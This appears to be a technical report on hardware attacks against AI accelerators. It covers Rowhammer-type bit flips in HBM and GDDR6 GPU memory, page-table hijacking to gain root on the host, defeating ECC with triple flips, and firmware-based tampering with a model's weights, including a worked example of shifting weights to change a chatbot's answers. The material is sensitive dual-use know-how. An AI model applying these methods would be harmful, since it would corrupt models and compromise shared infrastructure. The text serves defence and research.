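TEE.fail and similar attacks work because server memory plugs into a socket, where an attacker can insert a circuit. HBM has no socket, and its data lines (1,024 in HBM3 and 2,048 in HBM4) run through the interposer, with their contacts underneath the dies. An attacker would have to open the package and reach those contacts without breaking the connection. According to *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3* (Murdock, 2022), HBM3 also lowered the signal voltage from 1.2 to 0.4 volts, which presumably makes the signals harder to pick up.

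The evidence for relying on this barrier is mostly indirect. proteanTecs, which sells chip-monitoring technology, points out that even standard factory test equipment can't test the links on the interposer, because they aren't exposed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that signals are much harder to modify if they stay inside a chip. Both are good reasons to expect that probing HBM would be difficult, but neither source reports an attempt. Petrie and Aarne also note that NVIDIA lets other devices in a server read HBM directly, so an attacker may not need to open anything unless confidential mode is on, which blocks this access.

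A cheaper variant of HBM4 may weaken the barrier. In 2026 JEDEC published SPHBM4, which uses the same DRAM dies but doesn't need a silicon interposer. It has 512 data lines instead of 2,048. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* reports that the contacts can be more than 90 micrometres apart and the links up to 20 millimetres long. Fewer, longer and more widely spaced wires should be easier to reach, but each one has to run four times as fast to carry the same traffic, which makes its signal harder to record.

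### Why heat and density matter

A program can hammer memory without touching the wires, and the design of HBM may make this easier. The stack sits next to a hot processor, and heat from the lower dies must pass through the upper ones. Hot cells lose charge faster, so DRAM that needs a refresh every 32 milliseconds at normal temperatures needs one every 16 above 85 °C. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, SK hynix concentrated on heat, packaging and the problems of taller stacks, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung pushes HBM toward logic, SK Hynix targets packaging*.

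Density affects bit flips because smaller cells sit closer together and hold less charge. The stacks the ETH team tested probably had four dies of 8 gigabits each, whereas HBM4 dies hold 24 or 32 gigabits. In ordinary DRAM, newer and denser chips have tended to need fewer row openings before a bit flips. It is reasonable to expect the same of HBM, but the 2023 experiments did not compare different generations of HBM or test the same stack at different temperatures.

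### Six stacks on programmable boards

In the main study, *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023), Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues tested six HBM2 stacks on FPGA boards, which gave them control over every memory command. For the main measurements, they turned off refresh and ECC, and they finished each Rowhammer test within 32 milliseconds so that ordinary leakage wouldn't cause errors. They hammered the rows on both sides of a victim row in turn and counted the flipped bits.

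A bit in the weakest row flipped after each neighbouring row was opened 14,531 times. This took 1.3 milliseconds, about 4 per cent of the refresh period. The weakest rows in the other five stacks needed between 15,500 and 18,087 openings. These thresholds are in the same range as the 10,000 openings reported for DDR4, so stacking doesn't appear to protect the cells.

With many more openings, 247 of the 8,192 bits in the worst row flipped, or 3 per cent. The stack with the weakest row also had the lowest average share of flipped bits, so a buyer can't rank stacks by one measurement.

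Differences within a stack were often larger than differences between stacks. In one stack, the worst channel had twice as many flips as the best. Pairs of channels behaved alike, probably because each pair shares a die. An attacker could save time by searching the weakest die first. Olgun and colleagues also left four stacks switched on for seven months and tested them again. About 51 per cent of the rows had more flips than before and 49 per cent had fewer, so the test gave little evidence that HBM becomes more vulnerable with age.

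The usual form of ECC would not have handled these errors. It adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, and can repair one flip or detect two. On one stack, the team examined 18 million 64-bit words and found nearly 975,000 with three or more flips. Most words with any flips had at least two. Errors that ECC catches can still help an attacker. A GPU stops using memory that fails too often, so someone who keeps causing errors could shorten the life of an expensive accelerator.

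### Holding a row open

RowPress is related to Rowhammer, but the program keeps a row open for a long time instead of opening it very often. *RowPress* (2023) demonstrated the effect in 164 DDR4 chips from all three major manufacturers and found signs that its physical cause differs from Rowhammer's. Kakolyris and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of rows are vulnerable in one manufacturer's older chips, and all rows are vulnerable in its newer chips.

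In HBM2, keeping each neighbouring row open for 35.1 microseconds cut the average number of openings needed for a flip by a factor of about 223. The table gives the team's results for a smaller set of rows. The last column is the average multiplied by two, for the two neighbours, and by the time per opening.

| Time open | Openings of each neighbour, average | Openings of each neighbour, lowest | Approximate total time at the average |
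|---|---|---|---|
| 29 nanoseconds | 83,689 | 29,183 | 7.5 ms |
| 3.9 microseconds | 1,519 | 335 | 12 ms |
| 35.1 microseconds | 376 | 123 | 26 ms |
| 16 milliseconds | 1 | 1 | 32 ms |

RowPress therefore takes longer than Rowhammer on average, even though it needs far fewer row openings. Needing fewer openings helps an attacker because many defences count them. A defence triggered after 10,000 openings would not be triggered by a row opened 376 times.

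The longest times in the table are unrealistic on a working GPU. A memory controller may postpone refresh commands until 35.1 microseconds have passed, but it has to make up for the delay, so it can't do this continuously. Sixteen milliseconds is far outside the standard. Shorter times are more plausible. Olgun and colleagues estimate that reading a whole row keeps it open for 128 nanoseconds, which a fast controller would normally allow. When they kept rows open for 116 nanoseconds instead of 29, with the same number of openings, the average share of flipped bits rose from 0.08 to 0.73 per cent.

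### A hidden defence

HBM2 has a version of target row refresh (TRR) that the standard doesn't mention. To find it, the researchers measured how long a row could hold its data without refresh. They then waited half that time, opened an adjacent row, sent an ordinary refresh command, waited the other half and checked the data. Sometimes the data had survived when it should have been lost, which meant that a mechanism inside the stack had detected the activity in the adjacent row and refreshed the row being tested.

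By varying the test on one stack, Olgun and colleagues learned that the defence detects rows that account for a large share of recent openings. Decoy rows, which also defeat TRR in ordinary memory, kept the real targets below that share. The attack then flipped many bits at the normal refresh rate. The researchers conclude that designers of HBM2 memory controllers can't rely on this defence and probably need to add their own.

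### What a program on a GPU doesn't control

The experiments show that the memory is vulnerable, but an attacker on a rented GPU would have much less control than the researchers did.

| Condition | In the laboratory | For a program on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh | Off, except in the test of the hidden defence | On, with timing set by the memory controller |
| ECC | Off | Usually on in data-centre GPUs |
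| Memory commands | The researchers chose each command and its timing | The controller reorders requests, and caches answer many of them |
| Row positions | The researchers worked out which rows are neighbours | The attacker has to infer them through several layers of address translation |
| Data in the rows | The researchers filled both victim and neighbours | The attacker chooses only the program's own data |
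| Temperature | Steady, with one stack held at 82 °C | Depends on workload and cooling |

Some of these obstacles are weaker than others. The test with decoys removed the objection about refresh, at least for one stack. An attacker doesn't need to map the memory as thoroughly as the researchers did, and ordinary programs have found enough weak cells on other types of DRAM. *RowPress Vulnerability in Modern DRAM Chips* (2024) describes an unprivileged program that caused RowPress flips on a real DDR4 computer, despite its Rowhammer protection. Caches and ECC are more serious obstacles, and experiments on FPGA boards can't show whether an attacker could overcome them on a particular GPU.

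### Thresholds that move

Designers usually set a defence to act before a row reaches its flip threshold. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025) found in *Variable Read Disturbance* that this threshold changes unpredictably. They tested 160 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 stacks, measuring one row in each module or stack 100,000 times, then many more rows 1,000 times each. The threshold varied in every row. The most extreme row flipped after 3,242 openings in one measurement and 11,498 in another. The team suspects the cause is tiny defects in the silicon that trap and release charge at random, but hasn't confirmed this.

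Such variation is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because an attacker can keep hammering a little longer, while a defender has to know the lowest value a row will ever reach. One row reached its minimum only after 94,467 measurements. Measuring every row in a bank of 262,144 rows that many times would take about 29 days, even if the rows flipped after only 1,000 openings. One of the HBM2 stacks has 16 times as many rows, so testing it one row at a time at the same rate would take more than 15 months.

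Manufacturers could add a safety margin instead. One defence slowed the simulated computer by 5.9 per cent with a 10 per cent margin and by 45 per cent with a 50 per cent margin. *Variable Read Disturbance* suggests combining a margin of more than 10 per cent with ECC, but doesn't guarantee that this would stop every bit flip.

### Flips hundreds of rows away

*ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) showed that opening a row can drain cells in distant rows as well as nearby ones. Opening a row changes the voltage on the column wires, which connect to cells throughout that block of memory and partly extend into the blocks on either side. In DDR4, one row could disturb up to 3,072 others. In one DDR4 module, bits flipped in rows 374 to 446 places away after 63.6 milliseconds, just before the 64-millisecond refresh period ended. Defences that refresh only a few neighbouring rows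 would miss these flips.

The result for HBM is much less alarming so far. In four HBM2 stacks from Samsung, the effect caused 1.61 to 2.43 times as many flips as ordinary leakage, but only after one to four seconds without refresh, which is at least 30 times the normal refresh period. The concern is about later generations, because the first flip came up to five times sooner in newer DDR4 chips than in older ones of the same capacity. Refreshing all the memory more often could counter the effect, but in simulation it reduced a computer's throughput by 42 per cent. A more selective method removed about 70 per cent of that loss.

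The direction of the flips matters for neural networks. ColumnDisturb changed only 1s to 0s in the tests, and RowPress causes more 1-to-0 flips than 0-to-1 flips. The worst damage to floating-point weights comes from 0-to-1 flips, so these effects may be less destructive to them than Rowhammer. Integer weights, however, can also change greatly when a 1 becomes a 0. For example, −5 is 11111011 in 8-bit form, and clearing its top bit turns it into 123.

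### What HBM3 and HBM4 added

All these measurements come from HBM2, and later standards include stronger protection. ECC support was optional in the first HBM standard, as discussed at The Memory Forum (2014). HBM3, which JEDEC released in January 2022, requires every stack to have its own ECC, known as on-die ECC.

Murdock describes two layers of error protection. The memory controller can add 16 check bits to each 256 bits of data. The stack treats all 272 bits as data and adds another 32 check bits. When the controller reads the block, the stack repairs what it can and reports one of four results: no error, one error corrected, several corrected, or errors it couldn't correct. The stack can also check its contents during refresh, which helps stop errors from accumulating. A GPU maker could use these reports to detect an attack early, since a sudden rise in corrected errors in one area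 would be suspicious.

JEDEC describes the on-die code as "symbol-based", meaning that it works on groups of bits. For example, a code with 16-bit symbols could divide the 272 bits into 17 symbols, add two check symbols, and then repair any one symbol, even if all 16 of its bits were wrong. This suits a manufacturing defect that damages adjacent bits, but not Rowhammer, which scatters flips. The worst HBM2 row averaged almost 8 flips per 256 bits, and these would rarely all land in one symbol. Olgun and colleagues considered a similar code proposed for HBM3 and concluded that it probably wouldn't be enough on its own.

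HBM3 therefore also supports refresh management, which aims to prevent the flips. When part of the memory has been unusually busy, the controller sends a command that gives the DRAM extra time, such as 350 nanoseconds, to refresh rows at risk. The DRAM chooses those rows, as *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) explains, so the protection depends on how well the manufacturer's private selection method works. The same work describes how two programs could communicate secretly through the pauses caused by a newer DDR5 defence.

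HBM4 adds directed refresh management, which JEDEC says improves protection against Rowhammer. A Korean patent application, *KR 20260066156 A* (2026), describes how the controller specifies a row and the memory refreshes it along with its immediate neighbours. GPU designers can now choose their own method of tracking frequently opened rows, and outsiders could review it if the designers published it. But a controller that counts openings without considering how long each row stays open could still miss RowPress, and refreshing immediate neighbours doesn't help against ColumnDisturb. HBM4 also works with controllers built for HBM3, which presumably don't send the new command.

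### Custom base dies

Changes to the base die may affect security more than any single command. Until HBM4, memory makers built the base die with the same process as the DRAM above it, and it did little more than pass data along. *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung now makes the base die on a 4-nanometre process designed for processors, and that SK hynix uses TSMC for its own. Customers can specify the base die's control functions and how it connects to their accelerator. NVIDIA's NVHBM, announced in August 2026, moves the memory controller from the accelerator into the HBM.

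A controller in the base die could improve Rowhammer defences. Its designers would work with the memory maker and could learn which rows are physically adjacent, which address remapping normally hides. A processor-grade base die also has more room for row counters, stronger ECC or encryption. These benefits are not guaranteed, and the reports on custom base dies discuss speed, power and cost but not security.

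The same change makes security depend more on the base die. Unless the accelerator encrypts data before sending it, the base die handles every weight and prompt in readable form, and a flaw in its controller could let one program reach another's memory. HBM stacks also have a test port. The ETH researchers used it to read the temperature, and a controller can use it to read HBM3's error records. If designers make more functions available through this port, they will need to restrict who can use it.

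More companies are also becoming involved in making high-bandwidth memory. *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, 2026) describes reports that Samsung will use TSMC alongside its own factory, though the arrangement isn't final, and that SK hynix is considering Intel. Micron has confirmed that it will use TSMC. When one company designs the base die, another makes it and a third stacks DRAM on top, a customer can't assume that the GPU maker has checked every part of the package. Attestation that measures only the GPU's own firmware would not cover a controller in the memory stack.

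## From 2025: Rowhammer on GPUs

The laboratory tests of HBM left open whether an ordinary program could flip bits in a real GPU's memory. In July 2025, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that one could do so in graphics memory. It reported eight bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC. Thirteen months later, researchers had used flips in GPU memory to take control of the host computer, even with ECC on.

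### Why GPUs were hard to hammer

An attacker has to know which data lies in neighbouring rows. NVIDIA's GPUs don't reveal physical addresses, even to an administrator, so Lin and colleagues had to infer the layout from small differences in read times. This took four hours per memory bank.

The bigger obstacle was the slowness of GPU memory reads, which take about 300 nanoseconds, compared with about 60 on an ordinary processor. A program that waits for each read to finish can make only roughly 100,000 row openings in 32 milliseconds. It has to divide these among many rows, because the A6000's memory has a form of target row refresh (TRR) that appears to track up to 16 rows per bank. With 20 rows, each gets only about 5,000 openings, but the weakest cell the team found needed about 12,300.

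The memory can open a row every 45 nanoseconds, and GPUs are designed to run thousands of threads at once. By reading in parallel, the team reached about 620,000 openings in 32 milliseconds. It lost part of this gain because the A6000 refreshes every row within 23 milliseconds and the attack had to synchronize with the refresh commands to get past TRR. That left 393,000 openings per refresh period, or about 16,000 for each row once the program added enough decoys. This is only a third more than the weakest cell needed to flip, which helps explain why the attack found so few flips.

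### Eight flips and five broken classifiers

The eight flips came from four banks, each hammered for 30 hours. To use the flips against a model, the attacker runs a program on the same GPU as the victim's, and the two programs take turns. ECC is off, and a popular memory manager gives freed memory to the next program that requests it. The attacker frees memory containing a weak cell just before the victim loads a model, so that one of the model's weights lands on the cell. The attacker can't choose which weight, but can try again with the model in a slightly different position.

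Two of the four flips the team tried changed the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight from 0 to 1, the most damaging kind of flip. The accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 80 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, and four other classifiers had similar losses. After eight attempts, the models had lost more than 99 per cent of their accuracy on average. The other two flips changed fraction bits and had almost no effect. The team found no flip that seriously damaged models with 32-bit weights.

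The danger seemed limited, because the attacker needed a shared card and the model's owner would soon notice its useless answers. Confidential computing, which assigns whole GPUs to one customer, would prevent such sharing. ECC, which is off by default on the A6000, would also have repaired all eight flips, because each was alone in its row. It takes up about 6 per cent of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent, which Lin and colleagues considered acceptable.

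### From GPU memory to the host

Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards in *GDDRHammer* and flipped bits on 16 of the 17 A6000s. Their method produced an average of 1,032 flips per gigabyte on the vulnerable cards, compared with 44 for the GPUHammer method on the same cards. The worst card had 17 times as many flips per gigabyte as the best. Much of the improvement came from hammering the rows on both sides of the victim row, which is difficult on a GPU because row numbers don't follow physical order.

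More bit flips gave attackers a choice of targets, and the most valuable were the GPU's page tables. These tables translate a program's addresses into physical locations and prevent one program from reading another's data. NVIDIA's GPUs store them in the same GDDR6 memory as other data.

Suppose an entry in one of the attacker's page tables points to page 5, which holds the attacker's own data. In binary, 5 is 0101. If the first bit flips, the entry points to 1101, or page 13, where the attacker has arranged for another of its page tables to be stored. After this one flip, the attacker's program can edit that table as if it were ordinary data, and can write entries that point to any page in the GPU's memory, including pages that belong to other programs.

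Each entry also has a field that determines whether the address is in the GPU's memory or the host's. Hu and colleagues changed this field from an unprivileged program and gained read and write access to all of the host's memory. Only 9.2 per cent of the flips they found were in a suitable place, but an attacker needs just one. Once they had found a suitable flip, the attack took an average of 63 seconds.

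Wan, Guo and colleagues did much the same in *GeForge* by corrupting the directory that leads to the page tables, so that the GPU used a forged table. They also extended the attack to the GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports that they caused 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on a second card.

Both attacks reach the host only if the IOMMU is off, because the IOMMU limits the GPU's access to host memory regardless of what the GPU's page tables contain. Turning it on therefore looked like a second defence.

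Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, showed that this defence was not enough either. The GPU has to share some memory with its driver on the host. The IOMMU permits the GPU to write to this memory, and the driver trusts the data there. After taking control of the GPU's memory, the attacker's program puts false values in the shared area, and bugs in the driver then cause the main processor to write to the wrong part of the kernel's memory. As with the driver exploits on phones, the IOMMU doesn't check the processor's writes. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Saileshwar, who worked on both GPUHammer and GPUBreach, as saying that the attack ends with a root shell, a command prompt with full control of the machine.

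An attacker who controls only the GPU can still do harm. In the same study, the researchers stole secret keys from NVIDIA's post-quantum cryptography library and read the weights of a language model. They also changed one branch instruction in the matrix-multiplication library, which cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80 per cent to zero. This left the weights unchanged, so a checksum over them would not detect the attack.

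Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. All of these attacks assumed that ECC was off, which was realistic because the team found two cloud providers renting out such cards with ECC off by default. But the assumption also meant that NVIDIA's advice still held. Hu and colleagues called ECC a stopgap, citing attacks that had defeated it on ordinary processors, though nobody had yet defeated it on a GPU.

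### What GPUThor changed

The earlier attacks activated each row next to the victim about as often as each decoy row, so most activations went to decoys. Attacks on CPUs had long favoured the rows next to the victim, but attempts to do this on a GPU had largely failed.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) explained why in *GPUThor*. A GPU saves time by merging requests for the same row, so a program that requests a row three times in quick succession may open it only once. The team found a way to make requests that the GPU doesn't merge. They also found that TRR intervenes much less often than earlier work had assumed, so the attack could use fewer decoys most of the time. Together, these changes raised the number of openings per refresh period from about 16,000 to as many as 110,000, around nine times the number needed to flip bits in the weakest cells.

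The team hammered four banks on each of four cards, for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off. It also ran the GPUHammer method on the same cards.

| Card | Flips with the GPUHammer method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per GB | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
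| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |

A double flip here means two wrong bits within the same 16 bytes, and a triple flip means three. There were 387 double flips and two triple flips in all.

Lin and colleagues report that GPUThor produces up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as the original GPUHammer result, which was equivalent to 16 flips per gigabyte. The 23,500 figure compares an A5000 with an A6000. On the same card, the increase ranged from 143 times on the A5000 to 2,602 times on the A6000. These smaller increases still bring GPUs close to the worst results for ordinary DDR4 memory, about 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

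Taking over an A6000 through its page tables took almost 22 hours with the GPUHammer method, nearly all of it spent looking for a usable bit flip. With GPUThor, it took 1.1 minutes, so someone who rents a GPU for an hour could now complete the whole attack.

### How three flips get past ECC

Workstation GPUs use a type of ECC that corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, often called SECDED. A small example, the (8,4) extended Hamming code, shows why a third flip defeats it. This code stores four bits of data in eight positions. The data goes in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

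- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Position 8 makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. Suppose the data is 1011. Positions 3, 5 and 7 contain 1, 0 and 1, which is an even number of 1s, so position 1 is 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 contain three 1s, so position 2 is 1. Positions 5, 6 and 7 contain two 1s, so position 4 is 0. The first seven positions now contain four 1s, so position 8 is 0 and the memory holds 0110 0110.

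When the hardware reads the word, it repeats the checks. If one bit has flipped, the total number of 1s is odd, and the numbers assigned to the failed checks add up to that bit's position.

| Flipped positions | Word in memory | Failed checks | Number of 1s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110 0110 | None | 4 | Data accepted |
| 6 | 0110 0010 | 2 and 4 | 3 | Position 6 corrected |
| 3 and 6 | 0100 0010 | 1 and 4 | 2 | Error detected but not corrected |
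| 3, 6 and 7 | 0100 0000 | 2 | 1 | Position 2 wrongly "corrected" |

If the attacker flips two bits, some checks fail although the total is even. No single flip can cause this combination, so the hardware reports an error it can't correct. If the attacker flips three bits, the total is odd again and only check 2 fails, exactly as if position 2 had flipped. The hardware therefore flips position 2, a fourth bit, and the word becomes 0000 0000. All the checks now pass, and the program receives 0000 instead of 1011 without a warning, which is called silent data corruption.

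Double and triple flips were so rare in earlier attacks because flips have to fall close together. If n flips land at random among m blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about

n² ÷ 2m

The four banks on the A5000 contain about 16.8 million blocks of 16 bytes. For 94,389 flips, the formula gives 266 pairs, and the team found 306. For the A6000, with twice as many blocks, it gives 49 pairs, and the team found 53. On one A6000, the GDDRHammer attack had found 379 flips in the same amount of memory, for which the formula gives 0.002 pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so a hundred times as many flips produce about 10,000 times as many pairs. ECC was effective against the early attacks mainly because they caused few flips.

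The 16-byte block is an assumption, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the layout of its error-correcting code. An earlier analysis suggested that the GPU stores two check bytes for every 32 bytes of data, and Lin and colleagues assume that each check byte protects half of the data. They sometimes saw the hardware correct two flips within the same 32 bytes, which supports this. But eight check bits can correct every single flip and detect every double flip in at most 120 bits of data, and 16 bytes contain 128. Either the real layout is different, or some double flips also get through undetected.

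### Attacks with ECC on

The best evidence therefore comes from running the attack with ECC on. The team could do this only on the A6000 in its own laboratory, since the cloud provider of the other three cards didn't let customers change the setting. Over about four days, across four banks, the attack caused 94 uncorrectable errors, about one an hour, and one silent corruption. In the silent corruption, as in the example, three bits flipped, the hardware changed a fourth, and the GPU counted the event as a corrected error.

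Uncorrectable errors can put a card out of service. On an A6000, one such error stops every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset. A bank produced an average of 23.5 in 24 hours of hammering. A study of GPUs in the cloud found that a repair takes 0.3 hours on average, so the errors would add about 7.05 hours of downtime:

7.05 ÷ (24 + 7.05) ≈ 22.7 per cent

The GPU would be unavailable for more than a fifth of the time. This estimate assumes that the attacker starts again after every reset. For the A5000, Lin and colleagues estimate one uncorrectable error every 20 minutes, which by the same calculation would make the GPU unavailable for about 47 per cent of the time.

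Each error also uses up a spare row of memory, because the GPU replaces the damaged row at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares, and the ninth error in a bank sets a flag that makes the card eligible for replacement under warranty. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. A dishonest owner could use the attack to get a new card from NVIDIA, and a malicious tenant could make a cloud company's healthy cards appear defective.

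Taking over the host is harder with ECC on, but still possible in two ways. One uses a silent corruption in a page table. Because the GPU reports no serious error, the attacker's program keeps running and can then take over the host as in GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU on.

The other uses a double flip. The hardware detects it, but the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, which can use the corrupted data until then. If the error is in a page table, the attacker's program can use that time to reach the host's memory and change the record of its own privileges, which takes less than one millisecond. The GPU then stops working, but the attacker remains in control of the host. This method works only if the IOMMU is off, as it often is on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. It also assumes that the attacker has already learned where the host keeps the privilege record.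 Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were suitable for this attack.

The team obtained root access both ways on the A6000, but first had to search for about four days to find suitable flips without using up the spare rows. The attack itself then took under two minutes. When ECC was off, the whole attack took about a minute. The demonstration also assumed that no other customer was using the GPU, which made its memory layout predictable. ECC no longer guarantees safety, but it still makes the attack thousands of times slower and causes errors that an alert administrator could notice. Such monitoring is limited because the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and a silent corruption doesn't use a spare row.

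Lin and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA asked the researchers to keep the work confidential until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. NVIDIA's July 2025 notice had recommended ECC as the main defence.

### Which GPUs flipped

The five attacks covered a range of cards.

| GPU | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
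| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips with all five attacks, on 16 of 17 cards in the largest test |
| RTX A5000, A4500 and A4000 | GDDR6 | Flips with GPUThor |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | Flips with GeForge |
| RTX 3080 for laptops | GDDR6 | No flips with GPUHammer or GPUThor |
| A10 | GDDR6 | No flips with GPUThor |
| Workstation cards of the Ada generation | GDDR6 or GDDR6X (sources differ) | No flips with GPUThor, or with GDDRHammer on eight cards |
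| L4 and L40 | GDDR6 | No flips with GPUThor |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No flips with GPUThor |
| A100 | HBM2e | No flips with GPUHammer |
| A30 | HBM2 | No flips with GPUThor |

All the vulnerable cards belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, and every card whose memory maker the researchers identified had Samsung chips. GDDRHammer produced no flips on eight workstation cards from Ada, the next generation, even when Hu and colleagues changed the attack's timing and choice of rows. If half of all Ada workstation cards were vulnerable, the chance of finding no flips on eight of them would be 1 in 256, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the method doesn't work on most of these cards.

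It is much less safe to conclude that their memory can't be hammered. An attack has to suit the TRR in a particular chip, and the researchers developed theirs on Ampere cards. A small change of method can also make a great difference. In early 2025, nobody had ever flipped a bit on an A6000, and the GPUHammer method found only 22 flips on the card where GPUThor later found 57,247. According to the GPUBreach study, NVIDIA's Rowhammer notice suggests that the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may all be affected.

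The results for HBM are weaker still. They come from one test on an A100, which used the oldest and least powerful of the five methods, and another on an A30, which covered 1 GB of its memory. The cells are probably not immune, because the A30 uses HBM2, and every HBM2 row that the ETH Zürich team tested had flips. The GPU may not open rows fast enough to cause flips, or its TRR may block these patterns. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar suggest that ECC inside the A100's memory could also have hidden single flips. Neither team tested an H100 or a Blackwell GPU, which handle much of the work in data centres. Their newer memory has stronger protection on paper, but neither study shows how well it works.

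### Repairs in hardware

In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues argue for stronger error correction, such as Chipkill, a server technology that can keep data intact when a whole memory chip fails. It would make silent corruption less likely but use more memory and bandwidth than the current ECC. Like the symbol-based code inside HBM3, Chipkill is poorly suited to Rowhammer's scattered flips. An attacker who can produce enough flips may also defeat a stronger code, though more slowly.

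Some newer GPUs limit the damage without changing the error-correcting code. Since the A100, NVIDIA's server GPUs have been able to stop the program that encounters an uncorrectable error while other users' programs keep running. This makes denial of service harder but doesn't help against silent corruption, because the GPU detects no error.

Preventing the flips is a better solution. The GPUThor paper recommends per-row activation counting, the DDR5 feature that makes decoys useless. When a row's count reaches a set limit, the chip signals the memory controller to pause while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows. With a limit of 4,000, for example, a row that GPUThor opened 110,000 times in one refresh period would trigger this protection 27 times.

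Counting also makes ECC more effective. If it stopped nine flips out of ten, double flips would fall by a factor of about 100. But nobody has yet measured how much these defences would slow a GPU. A standard also has no effect until manufacturers use it. Hu and colleagues point out that the GDDR6 standard already includes refresh management, the less precise defence found in HBM3, and that ordinary processors with DDR5 don't send the necessary commands even though their memory supports them.

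Integrity tags, like those that detect altered data in encrypted memory, would detect three bit flips as reliably as one. Tagging all of a GPU's memory would add a lot of traffic, but page tables take up only a tiny part of that memory. Tagging only the page tables would block the known route to the host with much less added traffic, although an attacker could still damage the weights.

Owners can't add any of these features to the cards they have, because the memory chips are soldered in place, but NVIDIA could change the driver. Hu and colleagues suggest keeping page tables physically apart from user data, so that a program can't hammer the rows next to them, and making the location of new tables unpredictable. Keeping them apart would require an accurate map of which rows are neighbours. Researchers have had to work this out by experiment, but the memory makers already know it.

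## From 2025: firmware, counterfeit parts and hardware Trojans

Firmware that runs beneath the operating system may be able to write any value to any weight, whereas Rowhammer can change a weight only where the attacker finds a weak memory cell. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found serious flaws in several kinds of server firmware, and in October 2026 the security company Eclypsium used this kind of access to change a language model's advice. A malicious circuit in the chip could do similar damage and would be much harder to remove, although the only publicly confirmed examples in AI accelerators are researchers' own.

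### The other computers in a server

When a server is switched on, the main processor first runs start-up firmware, usually a type called UEFI. As *hardware init review* explains, most of this firmware's work is now setting up the main memory. The firmware then loads the operating system.

A separate chip, the baseboard management controller (BMC), lets administrators run the server remotely. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, administrators can use it to install firmware even when the server is powered off. Many AI servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. The DPU takes over networking, encryption and some security work from the main processor. Each GPU also runs its own firmware.

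| Firmware | How it can reach the weights |
|---|---|
| Start-up firmware | Controls all of main memory before the operating system starts, and can alter that system as it loads |
| BMC | Can replace the start-up firmware, and on some servers can read and write main memory directly |
| DPU or other network card | Can read and write main memory by DMA, unless the IOMMU prevents it, and sometimes GPU memory too |
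| GPU | Controls the GPU's own memory |

Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny demonstrated the BMC's direct route on HPE servers in 2018. A network card may be able to reach GPU memory because AI clusters often copy data between GPUs in different servers without passing it through main memory.

An edge box usually has no BMC or DPU, but its start-up firmware is just as sensitive because the model weights are in the same LPDDR memory as the operating system.

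### A chatbot with altered weights

*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, CNN, 29 October 2026) describes how Eclypsium researchers remotely altered a model's weights, which raised its estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In a second test, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. According to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), such an attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing.

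Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the work as a joint demonstration with NVIDIA, which made the platform under attack. Eclypsium's full report is *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*. A passage quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) explains that any component with enough privileges can alter the model's weights or system prompt once they are in host or GPU memory. As with Rowhammer, the change comes after operators have verified the model.

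Changing an answer may not require changing much of the model. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying several thousand internal values by that word's weights and adding the results. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 20 per cent and "no" 80 per cent, and that the internal values have an average size of 1. An attacker shifts each of the 4,096 weights for "yes" by 0.0005, up or down to match the sign of the internal value it multiplies. The score for "yes" rises by about 2, which multiplies its odds by nearly 8:

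0.20 ÷ 0.80 × e^2.05 ≈ 1.94

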